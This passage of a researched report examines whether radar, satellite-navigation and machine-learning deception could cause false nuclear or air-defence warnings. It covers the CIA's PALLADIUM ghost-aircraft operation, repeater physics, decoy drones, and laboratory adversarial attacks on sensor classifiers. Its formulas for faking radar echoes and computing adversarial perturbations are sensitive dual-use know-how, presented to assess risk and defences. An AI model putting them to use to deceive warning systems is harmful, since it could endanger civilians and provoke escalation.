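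AI could help a third party most by making the deception easier to carry out and harder to trace. Avin and Amadae describe how an attacker could use machine learning to search an opponent's software for weaknesses, take over other people's computers to launch the attack, and make the attack's network traffic look normal. They see these tools as extending old methods more than creating new ones, and acknowledge that it is not always easy to see how compromising a peripheral system could lead to a nuclear launch. Futter doubts that states want to cause a launch, but he takes third parties seriously. He thinks they would find it easier to provoke or deepen a nuclear crisis than to hack a weapon.

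AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* counters that armed forces are adopting AI rapidly but not for nuclear decisions. That would address the fear of machines launching missiles, but not Johnson's scenarios, in which people make every decision and AI is used by the forger or in the intelligence system that passes the forgery on.

### Geist's case for deception

Edward Geist, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argues that AI-assisted deception could make nuclear war less likely. Karadeniz (2025), reviewing Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes his idea of "fog-of-war machines", which combine deepfakes, signal spoofing and radar deception. Geist thinks AI may help a country hide its missiles, whereas many strategists worry that it will let an attacker find them all and destroy them in a surprise attack. An attacker who cannot be sure of finding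 every missile has to expect retaliation, so deterrence can hold, according to the summary of Geist's argument in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

Geist and Johnson disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly describe the deception of different people. Geist describes an attacker who is looking for targets and becomes more cautious when uncertain. In Johnson's account, forged signals confuse a defender who is trying to decide whether an attack has begun, and who may respond to uncertainty by launching if they fear losing their missiles within minutes. A transmitter that hides a missile launcher from an attacker behind false radar echoes could also put false aircraft on a defender's screen.

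Both arguments depend on W, the harm of waiting when an attack is real. If decoys and false signals help a country's missiles survive, W is smaller, and its leader can demand stronger evidence before launching. Writing about AI more generally, Horowitz (2026) similarly concludes that the more confident nuclear states are that they could retaliate after an attack, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. He adds that this is still an early judgement. If he is right, countries that doubt their weapons would survive face the greatest danger from a false warning and also have the strongest reason to use AI to speed up the decision.

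## Deliberate radar and signal deception in the field

In the early 1960s, under the code name PALLADIUM, the CIA put false aircraft tracks on Soviet radar screens and watched how the defenders reacted. One of these operations took place during the Cuban missile crisis.

### PALLADIUM

The purpose of the deception was to measure how well Soviet radars and their operators could detect aircraft, Eugene Poteat explains in *Engineering in the CIA*. Poteat was a CIA engineer working on Oxcart, a spy plane meant to fly at about 90,000 feet and more than three times the speed of sound, with a shape and materials that would return only a faint radar echo. Nobody in Washington knew how faint the echo had to be to escape notice. American aircraft had already measured the Soviet radars' power and coverage, but not the sensitivity of the receivers or the skill of the operators. The way to learn about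 those was to show the operators targets of known size and find out which ones they noticed.

Poteat's equipment picked up a radar's pulse, held it for a moment and sent it back, so that the radar registered an echo from an aircraft that wasn't there. It was harder to know whether anyone had seen the false aircraft. The team eventually found it could listen to some of the links on which the Soviets reported their radar tracks. Each operation therefore needed CIA engineers to create the false echoes, listeners from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and a military unit to support both.

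For the Cuban operation, the team put its equipment on a US Navy destroyer from Key West, Florida. The ship stayed out of sight of the Soviet radars near Havana, with only its antenna above the horizon, and created what looked like an American fighter about to fly over Cuba. Meanwhile, a submarine had slipped into Havana Bay, where it was to surface just long enough to release balloons carrying metal spheres of different sizes, which would rise into the false aircraft's path.

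The ghost aircraft on the early-warning radar was meant to make the crews of the SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles switch on their own radar and prepare to fire. A metal sphere gives the same echo from every side, so the smallest sphere that the SA-2 operators reported would show how small an aircraft's echo could be before they lost it.

Cuban fighters took off to intercept the ghost aircraft, and the engineers kept it just ahead of them. Then the listeners heard a Cuban pilot tell his controllers that he had the aircraft in sight and was about to shoot it down. Poteat nodded, and an engineer switched the ghost off. *Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (Poteat, 2014), a later version of the account, adds that Cuban fighters had fired on a Liberian-registered freighter the day before, and that Poteat's team therefore expected them to be willing to attack an American ship.

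The CIA learned that Soviet radars would detect and track Oxcart as soon as it came over the horizon. It also learned how small an echo a later aircraft would need to avoid detection, and Poteat credits the F-117 and B-2 with meeting that goal. He judged the Soviet radars excellent and their operators proficient. Proficiency did not protect the operators from being fooled by the ghost, since an operator who is good at noticing faint echoes will also notice faint false ones.

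The pilot's report is the most useful detail for anyone designing a warning system. His sighting depended on the radar's false echo, because he was looking for an aircraft that his own side's radar had already reported. It would still have looked like independent confirmation, since eyesight and radar work on different physical principles.

Both versions are memoirs that Poteat published more than 35 years after the event. Another participant, T.D. Barnes, gave a similar account in The War Zone's *Area 51 Veteran And CIA Electronic Warfare Pioneer Weigh In*. He too recalled a fighter pilot who claimed to see the target, and even to have a lock on it. But Barnes said the equipment was on a cargo aircraft, not a destroyer, so he was either describing another operation or remembering this one differently.

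In August 1964 Poteat's boss asked him whether North Vietnamese torpedo boats had really attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, or whether someone had spoofed the radar of one of them, the *Maddox*. Poteat asked about the weather, the boats' speed and other ships nearby, but his boss came back with no further information and wanted an answer soon. After about an hour Poteat decided to accept the radar operator's account. The next morning's newspaper reported that President Johnson had authorised the bombing of North Vietnam.

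He later learned that there had been thunderstorms and rough seas that night and that the blips had never formed the steady tracks of attacking boats, and he concluded that there had been no boats. His superiors had asked him to choose between a real attack and electronic deception, but the blips were apparently neither. He was one of the CIA's leading experts on false radar targets, yet he could not work this out in an hour from fragments of a log. A missile-warning crew has only minutes to judge whether an alert is real.

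### What a convincing ghost requires

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), and the pulse has to go out and come back, so each microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to the measured distance. If a repeater holds the pulse for 100 microseconds before sending it back, the target appears 15 km farther away than the repeater. If the delay then grows by one microsecond every second, the target appears to move away at 150 metres per second, or 540 km/h.

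Delay alone will not satisfy a modern radar, which also measures speed directly from the change in frequency that a moving object causes in its echo. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, describe a false echo as a copy of the radar's pulse, s(t), altered in four respects:

false echo = A × s(t − τ) × e^(i(2πft + φ))

A is the strength of the copy, τ is its delay, f is its frequency shift and φ is its phase (its position in the wave's cycle). When the delay implies a speed of 150 metres per second but the frequency shift implies a stationary object, the mismatch is a good reason for the software to reject the track.

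A false echo's strength must also change realistically with distance. A real echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out on its way back. An aircraft that closes from 100 km to 50 km therefore returns an echo 16 times as strong, and a repeater on a stationary ship has to imitate that increase. The repeater does not need much power. Calatrava and colleagues note that a false echo can be weaker than a real aircraft's echo in the same area, as long as it exceeds the radar's detection threshold.

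Direction is the hardest of these to fake from one place. A radar determines a target's direction from where its antenna is pointing when the echo arrives, so a simple repeater can create ghosts only on the line from the radar through the repeater. This is probably why Poteat's team took such trouble to keep the destroyer, the submarine and the ghost in line between Havana and Key West. A more elaborate repeater can produce false directions by synchronising with the sweep of the radar's beam, but this requires knowing the sweep pattern.

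### Digital repeaters and the defences against them

In the 1970s, engineers made radars harder to fool by having them combine many pulses in exact step. An analogue copy that was slightly out of step spread across the frequency spectrum, and the radar did not register it as a target. In the 1990s, deceivers overcame this defence with digital radio frequency memory, which samples a pulse, stores it as numbers and replays it almost perfectly, with a delay and frequency shift set by a computer.

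BriteStorm, a device from the defence company Leonardo UK, uses this technology. According to New Atlas' *Electronic warfare system creates fleets of phantom aircraft*, it weighs 2.5 kg, can ride on a drone ahead of an attacking force and can create false radar returns resembling dozens of fighters and missiles. The Royal Air Force has flight-tested it, but the performance claims come from Leonardo. The evidence for Mockingbird, a newer Ukrainian system, is just as thin. Its maker says it imitated one type of radar and several kinds of drone signal in combat, but has neither identified the radar nor published independent measurements, according to TechRadar's *Mockingbird system uses fake RF emissions to bait enemy sensors*. Armed forces have little reason to disclose which enemy radars they have fooled, so the case from 1962 remains easier to examine than any current one.

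The open literature describes defences against radar deception. Calatrava and colleagues survey several that a single radar can use, all of which involve trade-offs.

| Defence | Why it works against a repeater | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Change the pulse each time | The repeater replays an earlier pulse, which no longer matches the current one | The varied pulses are harder to combine, so spurious peaks can hide weak real targets; recovering them takes heavy computation |
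| Change the signal within each pulse | Some repeaters copy fragments of a pulse and replay them at once, and the fragments no longer fit together | The receiver needs more complex processing, and a deceiver may learn a regular code |
| Test echoes for signs of copying | Digital copying leaves small errors in the signal | Engineers must know what genuine echoes look like and choose a threshold; strong false signals make the test less reliable |
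| Train a neural network to recognise types of deception | Each method leaves a characteristic pattern | It needs large amounts of training data, and a model trained on simulations may work only on simulations |

The neural network in the last row may also introduce a weakness of its own, since an attacker can calculate inputs to mislead it.

A repeater's false target appears in the direction of the repeater, so radars at different sites show it in different places. Suppose a repeater lies 100 km due north of radar A and delays each pulse enough to add 50 km. Radar A shows an aircraft 150 km to the north. Radar B, 50 km east of A, also shows one 50 km beyond the repeater, but along its own line of sight, which runs west of north. The two false positions are 23 km apart. A real aircraft would appear in the same place on both radars, so the mismatch reveals the deception.

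This defense requires extra stations, secure links between them and closely synchronized clocks, and it doesn't rule out deception. Calatrava and colleagues cite research on groups of jammers, including drone swarms, that coordinate their signals to deceive a network of radars, though the deceiver must solve the geometry for every receiver at the same time.

Defenders can respond to jamming by switching to a different kind of sensor. Nalty, in *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, an official US Air Force history, records that North Vietnam's missile crews began to use optical sights in 1968. American jamming could not affect the sights, but the crews needed good visibility to use them. The crews also took tracking data from other radars so that their own could stay silent until shortly before launch, and by 1972 some had moved to a less heavily jammed set of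 frequencies. The Americans responded with a jammer designed for a different purpose. The optical sights also let the defenders deceive pilots by transmitting from one site to hold their attention while another site tracked them optically and fired from an unexpected direction.

### Decoys that nobody has to believe

Russia's decoy drones over Ukraine are the largest current example of field deception. Russia launches them alongside Shahed attack drones, and they are small, cheap and mostly unarmed. Some carry a Luneburg lens, a ball whose layers focus incoming radar waves and send them back towards the radar. *Geran decoys with Luneburg lens are being massively used against air defense* (2026), from the Russian site www1.ru, reports that the lens makes a plywood and foam body appear as a large target. The site is a weak source, but the principle is well established.

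*December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 5,131 launches in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones and 2,066, or 40%, were decoys. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives a similar share of decoys for large attacks in 2026. It puts the price of one common decoy at $2,000 to $3,000, compared with $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed.

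Ukrainian commanders know that many of the drones are decoys but shoot at them anyway. An air force spokesman told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Ukrinform, that each one is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude, and that the air force cannot identify the exact target in flight. At the December rate, each point has about a 60 percent chance of being a strike drone. This justifies firing, because a mistaken shot wastes some ammunition or an interceptor, while a strike drone that gets through may kill people or destroy a power station.

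Decoy drones can draw fire from air defences because letting a real attack through does more harm than firing at a decoy. A nuclear launch reverses that comparison. A leader who thinks a mistaken launch is far more harmful than waiting needs very high odds of a real attack, and a decoy that only creates doubt cannot raise the odds that far. The same method should therefore not work on a president, although it could exhaust the air defences around a warning radar.

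More sophisticated decoys imitate the details of an aircraft's radar echo. The American ADM-160 MALD, a small jet-powered decoy that aircraft launch ahead of a raid, alters and returns radar pulses so that it appears to have the length of a full-sized aircraft. It also reproduces the flicker that a jet engine's spinning blades add to an echo. A human or machine classifier might use these features to distinguish a decoy from a bomber. BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* reports that the manufacturer, Raytheon, has restarted production.

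It is still publicly unknown whether field decoys fool machine-learning classifiers. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision. The writer, who fought at Pokrovsk in Ukraine, describes making a fake radio call from a command post there, pretending to be in a trench that Russian troops might have occupied. Two minutes later, a drone's camera showed Russian soldiers coming out to check, revealing that they held the trench. This was a human reaction, and the writer, who now runs a company that makes decoys, concedes that the effect on automated classifiers is proposed and has not been observed.

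### False positions for aircraft and ships

Satellite navigation is easier to spoof than radar. A receiver calculates its position from the timing of signals that travel more than 20,000 km and arrive extremely weak, so a stronger transmitter on the ground can replace them with counterfeits. The usual targets are drones and missiles. Ukraine's Night Watch unit says it diverted two ballistic missiles into the Dnipro River this way. Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare* reports that navigation apps in Kyiv placed their users in Peru at about the same time. The app errors are better evidence of spoofing than the missile crashes, because it can be hard to tell whether interference or a malfunction brought a missile down.

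Airliners flying near spoofing transmitters have experienced something very close to the false warnings that concern missile defence. An aircraft's ground-proximity system compares its position with a stored map of the terrain. If the position is false, the system may warn of a mountain ahead and instruct the crew to pull up while the plane is cruising at a safe height, even though the software is working correctly. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, reports an estimate that interference of all kinds affects around 900 flights a day.

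Crews can check their position against radar, ground transmitters and inertial navigation, which works out a position from the aircraft's own movements, but each has limits. Inertial readings drift during a long flight, ground transmitters exist only where someone maintains them, and checking takes attention from other work. One counterfeit signal can also cause errors in the clocks and the weather radar, so instruments that appear separate may share the same error.

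The loss of trust in alarms may do more harm. In TRT World's *False GPS signal surge near conflict zones complicates flight operation*, a manager at a European airline explained that crews must obey the first alarm even when they think it is false, but turn it off if it sounds again and they have found no danger. This rule is sensible for an airliner, but it lets a spoofer get a crew to disable a warning system by setting it off twice. Hunt quotes the president of the international pilots' federation, who fears that his colleagues are becoming desensitised. This is a side effect of the spoofing, but an attacker preparing a real strike would want to desensitise a missile-warning crew in the same way.

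Automatic detection of spoofing is developing slowly. Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026) describes JASPER, a European tool that would recognise suspicious navigation signals and warn pilots in the cockpit. The US Federal Aviation Administration still cannot detect spoofing as it happens, even though a 2022 episode around Dallas delayed more than 230 departures. Its officials blamed budget constraints, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (November 2026) from GAO, the congressional audit office.

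Spoofed navigation can also mislead others about a ship's movements, because most large ships broadcast their identity, position and course over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). On 10 March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, ships off the United Arab Emirates falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, reports that the tracking service MarineTraffic exposed the false movements by comparing the tracks with the ships' reported headings and with other traffic. A heading normally comes from the ship's compass, which satellite spoofing does not affect.

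False tracks of warships are more dangerous. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how an analyst found a distinctive pattern in the fake tracks of nine Swedish naval vessels, then searched a worldwide database for it. The search found matching tracks for nearly 100 American and European naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021. Satellite images confirmed that 15 of these vessels, from seven countries, were not where their tracks placed them. The ships had apparently broadcast nothing, and someone had inserted the positions into the data, but the investigation could not establish how.

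Some of the tracks showed NATO warships entering Russian waters. On 18 and 19 June 2021 the British destroyer HMS *Defender* appeared to sail to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, while a live webcam showed it docked in Odessa. Four days later the ship did pass through the disputed waters off Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. Anyone relying on AIS that week would have seen both the false approach and the real one, though there is no sign that the false track influenced the Russian response.

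The webcam was a cheap, independent check. Satellite images are also independent, but the free ones from a European radar satellite cover a given spot in the region only about every other day. Many suspicious tracks occurred between passes, including one that showed the destroyer USS *Roosevelt* four nautical miles inside Russian waters. Analysts can wait days for an image or do without one, but a missile-warning crew needs a second source within minutes.

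### From air defence to missile warning

Infrared warning satellites only receive, so a repeater has no pulse to copy, alter and send back. To deceive them, an adversary would have to use a physical decoy that burns and climbs like a rocket, or break into the data link.

Large warning radars send out pulses, so the physics used off Havana applies to them too, but a convincing false missile would be much harder to create. Once its engines stop, a real missile coasts under gravity, so software can predict its path and trace it back to a launch point. A false missile would need the right height, speed and direction at every moment after it rose over the horizon. A repeater on a ship stays in roughly one direction from the radar, which was enough to imitate a fighter flying in from Key West but would not be enough to imitate a warhead coming over the Arctic.

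To fool both sensors, the deceiver would have to burn the heat source at the place and time from which the fake radar track later appears to have come. That could be thousands of kilometres from the radar and some nine minutes before the radar's first detection. Comparing the heat signal with the radar track is one of the easiest consistency checks available, because a country with both systems already has the data.

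The closest public parallel to such a joint deception is NEMESIS, a US Navy programme that links drones, decoys and jammers so that their false signals agree. The War Zone describes it as able to fool many sensors over a large area at once with false fleets of ships and submarines and false formations of aircraft. If it works as described, agreement among several sensors is weaker evidence in a naval battle than it seems. But the description does not include false missile launches, and imitating a rocket's heat well enough to fool a satellite is a different problem.

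The protection is weaker wherever a warning depends on radar alone. Postol's estimates suggest that Russia could have to rely on radar alone to detect a missile fired from a nearby submarine. Even then, a false missile would need a believable trajectory. False bombers or cruise missiles would be easier to create, since aircraft can turn, slow down and appear from almost any direction. The PALLADIUM team created a false fighter with 1960s equipment. There is better evidence for creating false aircraft on an air-defence radar during a crisis than for any other way of deceiving an early-warning system from outside.

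## Laboratory attacks on machine-learning recognition

A false radar echo has to behave like a real aircraft or missile, or the defender's software and operators may notice the difference. An adversarial example only has to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, and it may look nothing like a missile to a person. If a model sorts tracks before anyone sees them, an attacker might get a false target through with a much cruder imitation than the ghost aircraft off Havana. Researchers have tested these attacks on cameras, radars and infrared sensors. In most of their experiments, the researchers tried to hide a real object from the model, which in a warning system would cause a missed attack, not a false warning.

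### Computing an adversarial example

An attacker can apply the mathematics of training to the input instead, leaving the model's internal numbers alone and changing the data in whichever direction increases the error. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues published in 2014, does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇J(x, y))

Here x is the original input as a list of numbers, y is its correct label, and J is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. For each number in x, the gradient, ∇J, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased. The sign function replaces each rate with plus or minus one, according to its sign. The attack then changes every number in x by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

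Suppose a model classifies tracks from four measurements. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results into a score z, and converts the score into a probability that the track is a missile, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). The track is harmless, so the loss rises with the score. The attacker therefore raises each measurement that has a positive weight by ε, set here at 0.15, and lowers each one that has a negative weight by the same amount.

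| Measurement | Weight | Original value | Change | Altered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 | +0.15 | 0.35 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Score z | | −0.9 | | 0.3 |
| Probability of a missile | | 29% | | 57% |

The model now classifies the harmless track as a missile. The changes are large compared with the original values because the attacker has only four inputs to alter. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If each had a weight of plus or minus 0.1, moving every input by 0.01 in the right direction would raise the score by about 3, enough to take a probability from 18% to 83%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.06. A model that copes well with ordinary sensor noise can therefore still fail when an attacker calculates the noise.

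The calculation requires the model's gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker has an exact copy of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker trains a substitute, calculates the change on that, and relies on the change to transfer to the real model. This often works because models that learn the same task tend to share some weaknesses.

An attacker who has not broken into a warning system cannot edit its data directly, so they have to print a pattern, position a reflector or transmit a waveform that produces the right change at the sensor. Distance, viewing angle and noise can disrupt that change. Attackers partly compensate by averaging the gradient over many simulated distortions and choosing a change that works across most of them.

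### Hiding an object and inventing one

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, usually conspicuous, that an attacker puts on or near an object. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) distinguishes between hiding attacks, which let an object escape detection, and appearing attacks, in which a patch resembles a target closely enough for the detector to report one. Attackers can also make a detector mislabel a real object.

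Only some of these attacks can directly cause a false warning. An appearing attack can, and so can one that makes the model label something harmless as a threat. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND Corporation study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, cites a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern caused a vision model to classify it as a rifle. An attack on a filter like Northrop Grumman's would also need to change a label, by making the model classify a harmless track as real.

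Appearing attacks, which are meant to make a detector report a non-existent object, work on ordinary cameras. *DisPatch* (2025) uses the APRICOT benchmark, which has 873 test images that each contain a patch made for this purpose. The benchmark counts an attack as successful if the detector draws a box that overlaps the patch and has a confidence above 0.3. This threshold is low, and a system that required higher confidence would reject some of these false detections.

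Making a system detect an object that isn't there seems to be harder than hiding a real one. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) tested both attacks in a mock shop where cameras identify the goods. A patch could hide an orange even when someone tilted it slightly or shone a light on it, but attempts to create false objects failed for some target classes. Changing an object's label was harder still, because the attacker had to suppress the true class as well as produce the false one.

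The difference probably depends on the detector's threshold. An attacker has to push the model's confidence below the threshold to hide an object and above it to invent one. A missile-warning system has a low threshold, which makes objects harder to hide and easier to invent than they would be with a detector in a shop.

### RAND's tests

RAND imagined an American force searching for a valuable enemy asset with aerial cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. AI systems would analyse the data, and people would review any detections. The enemy could hide the asset or flood the reviewers with decoys. RAND examined only the first option and left false positives to future work, citing limited time, limited resources and its sponsor's preference.

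The researchers first measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. The network classified 73% of unaltered images correctly.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's internal numbers | 8% |
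| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so even the least informed attacker removed most of the network's recognition ability. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. Secrecy about the model therefore offered little protection in this test. But the attacker could change every pixel of every image, which in practice would require breaking into the computers. The researchers also used a deliberately simple network, and RAND warned that the results might differ for other models.

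In a physical test, researchers drove a Jeep with printed patches on it around a desert property while a drone filmed from up to 400 feet. The patches targeted three detection models that the researchers knew completely. When the researchers added patches to the images digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero, but the printed patches were much less effective. At around 100 feet, they disrupted how the models located the Jeep, and in some frames the models reported two objects where there was one. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the effect disappeared. RAND estimated that hiding something from a real surveillance aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field.

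RAND also calculated that a patch with a 99% success rate would still let the software identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, because video at 30 frames per second gives the software so many chances. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, which is doubtful when the same patch appears in all of them. Tracking software also makes it harder to invent a target, because it looks for a series of detections. If a fake had a 50% chance of success each time and needed ten successes in a row, it would work about once in a thousand attempts. The attacker's odds would be better if one success made the next more likely.

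The radar test used synthetic aperture radar, in which a moving radar combines echoes from successive positions into an image of the ground. RAND placed pictures of military vehicles in larger radar scenes and trained a model to find and identify them. The model scored 57 out of 100 on a combined measure of both tasks. Adding the simulated echo of a one-foot metal corner reflector to the centre of each vehicle reduced the score to 32. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. RAND then retrained the model on vehicles with reflectors, and the score recovered to 56.

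Simple attacks sometimes work better than calculated adversarial examples. In a test on Mandarin speech, a program identified speakers correctly 82% of the time. An adversarial example reduced this to 70%, but slightly lowering the recording's sampling rate, a change that listeners did not notice, reduced it to 32%. RAND made a similar argument about radar. A transmitter that can put false information anywhere in an image will also fool a human analyst, so an attacker who has one gains nothing by using noise that fools only software. This argument is weaker for missile warning, where full imitation is so difficult that an attacker may manage only a partial one.

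RAND's discussion of sensor fusion relies on an accident rather than an experiment. In 2018 an Uber test car with a camera, a radar and a laser scanner killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software reclassified her at least six times, discarding its record of her movement each time. RAND concluded that two of the three sensor systems had not detected her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. It recommended software that keeps a continuous record of each object even when the label changes. The accident shows that different sensors can fail together without an attacker, although the error here was a missed object rather than a false alarm.

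RAND judged that hiding attacks pose less risk to American military systems than the academic literature implies. It could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that their results were cherry-picked. Many of the practical obstacles to hiding a target would also apply to creating a false one, since a pattern too small for the camera to resolve can do neither. But a false target helps the defender by attracting attention, whereas a well-hidden one leaves no sign that anything went wrong. RAND noted that each exposed fake also gives the defender an example to train on.

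### Radar experiments in 2025 and 2026

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated a more careful version of the reflector attack. They used MSTAR, a set of radar images that American defence agencies produced in the 1990s, showing ten kinds of military vehicle, and attacked a classifier that was 99.6% accurate on clean images. Their attacker knew the model and the radar's specifications but not the direction from which the radar would image the vehicle. The attacker had four metal corners, each 30 centimetres across, to place on and around the vehicle.

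An optimisation program chose the corner reflectors' positions and angles, and the classifier then misidentified an average of 69% of the images it had previously got right. The figure was 7% when the reflectors were placed at random, so the attack's success came from the optimised placement rather than the bright spots alone. Using eight optimised reflectors raised the rate from 69% to 82%, and using three reduced it to 41%. The attack often transferred to other models, and reflectors optimised against the original classifier fooled a different one 77% of the time.

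This attack alters labels, and any wrong label counts as a success. Making a lorry look specifically like a missile launcher would be harder. The experiment was entirely simulated, and Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on this type of radar. They suggest that adversarial attacks appeal partly because they tend not to escalate into physical conflict. That may be true of disguising a tank, but it would not be true of making a harmless vehicle look like a launcher preparing to fire.

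Two experiments from Fudan University in Shanghai focused more on digital images. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) slightly warped radar images and found that recognition models depend too heavily on the background around a target. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) computed patches that correspond to the effects of electronic jamming. They say an attacker could potentially deliver these patches with a transmitter, but they did not test this.

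Early-warning and air-defence radars do not usually produce pictures of the ground, but some record a range profile, a one-dimensional plot of how strongly different parts of a target reflect along the radar's line of sight. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) notes that most methods for recognising targets from these profiles assume clean or only slightly corrupted data, and that jamming degrades these methods by overlapping with the target's reflections. An attacker may therefore be able to confuse such a model with jamming instead of an adversarial example.

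In October 2026, Xing, Dai and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology published the experiment closest to air defence in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*. They studied cognitive radars, which use machine learning to recognise what is happening around them and adapt. Their experiment targeted the part that identifies the type of incoming jamming so that the radar can choose a response.

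Real military radar data are secret, so the researchers simulated 1,000 examples of each of ten types of jamming. Nine neural networks identified the types with more than 98% accuracy. For each attack, the researchers used one network as the attacker's substitute and another as the victim. They altered the jamming signal by at most 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, in 20 steps, averaging the gradient over random time shifts, phase rotations and noise. To keep the change from depending on how one network processes a long signal, they also cut the signal into segments and distorted each one separately.

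Across all 72 pairings of different networks, the attack succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 40% for the single-step fast gradient sign method and 57% for the best of the other existing methods. Success depended on how different the two networks were. Changes calculated on networks designed to detect local patterns succeeded 77% of the time against networks that process a signal in sequence, but only 53% against transformers, which compare all parts of a signal at once.

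Some types of jamming create false aircraft, including a repeater-like type that produces three to six false targets. The attack itself creates none. It adds a calculated change to the jamming signal, and in the simulation this change did not weaken the false targets when the receiver processed them. An attacker with a repeater could therefore keep the false targets at full strength while the radar misidentified the jamming method. This is direct evidence against relying on a neural network alone to recognise deception.

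However, all ten categories in the experiment were types of jamming, with none for a clean signal. A successful attack made the model misidentify the type of jamming, but the radar would still have reported jamming. To produce a convincing false warning, an attacker would have to make the model classify a deceptive signal as genuine, which this experiment did not test.

### Infrared patches that hide people and cars

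The recent infrared experiments went further than the radar ones because the researchers built their patches and tested them outdoors or in real scenes, nearly always to hide something. For *AdvDyn* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues, also from the National University of Defense Technology, built a panel of 24 units whose infrared brightness changes with an electric signal while the temperature stays the same. A person wearing the panel can switch patterns to suit the background. The researchers calculated the patterns from a detection model's gradients and trained them to make the person's features resemble the surroundings.

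Chen and colleagues report a 96% attack success rate on digital images. In physical tests at different distances and angles, a fixed pattern had an average success rate of 77%. Switching the pattern raised the rate to as much as 92% in wild and urban settings. The drop from digital to physical tests was much smaller than in RAND's drone test, presumably because these detectors were used on people at close range.

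*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) used a simpler cold patch that does not have to be recalculated for each person or scene. The researchers tested it digitally on five infrared datasets and nine pedestrian detectors, using a search method that does not need the model's gradients, and report a 93% success rate in physical experiments. Success rates from different studies cannot safely be ranked against each other. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026), which also hides people with patches in digital and physical tests, criticises earlier work for inconsistent evaluation methods.

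A fourth infrared experiment is more relevant to sensor fusion. *CDUPatch* (2025) placed one coloured patch on a car and deceived visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time. The patch's colours control how it looks to both kinds of camera. The attack also worked on models that the researchers had not used to design it, and with the camera 10 to 100 metres away. Two sensors can therefore share a weakness even when they detect different kinds of radiation. However, both cameras viewed the same surface from the same direction, whereas an infrared satellite and a ground radar observe a missile much more independently.

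None of these patches would work on a missile-warning satellite, because they alter the shape of a person or car in an image with many pixels, while the satellite follows a bright point over time. To influence a classifier of missile tracks, an attacker would have to change how a large heat source moves and how its brightness varies. No one appears to have published a test of this, even in simulation.

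### Experiments that create false events

The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes MadRadar, which can make a car's radar report an object that isn't there, miss one that is, or report one in the wrong place. Earlier attacks relied on knowing the radar's settings or synchronising with it, but MadRadar estimates the settings of an unknown radar in real time. It spoofs the signal rather than exploiting a weakness in a learned model, so it belongs in the same category as the repeaters used in the field.

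Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, studied attacks on the kind of short-range radar scanner used to find weapons under airline passengers' clothes. The attacker chooses a false image, uses gradients to calculate the signal that would make the scanner produce it, and transmits that signal during the scan. The false image replaces the real one, so a person looking at the screen would see it too.

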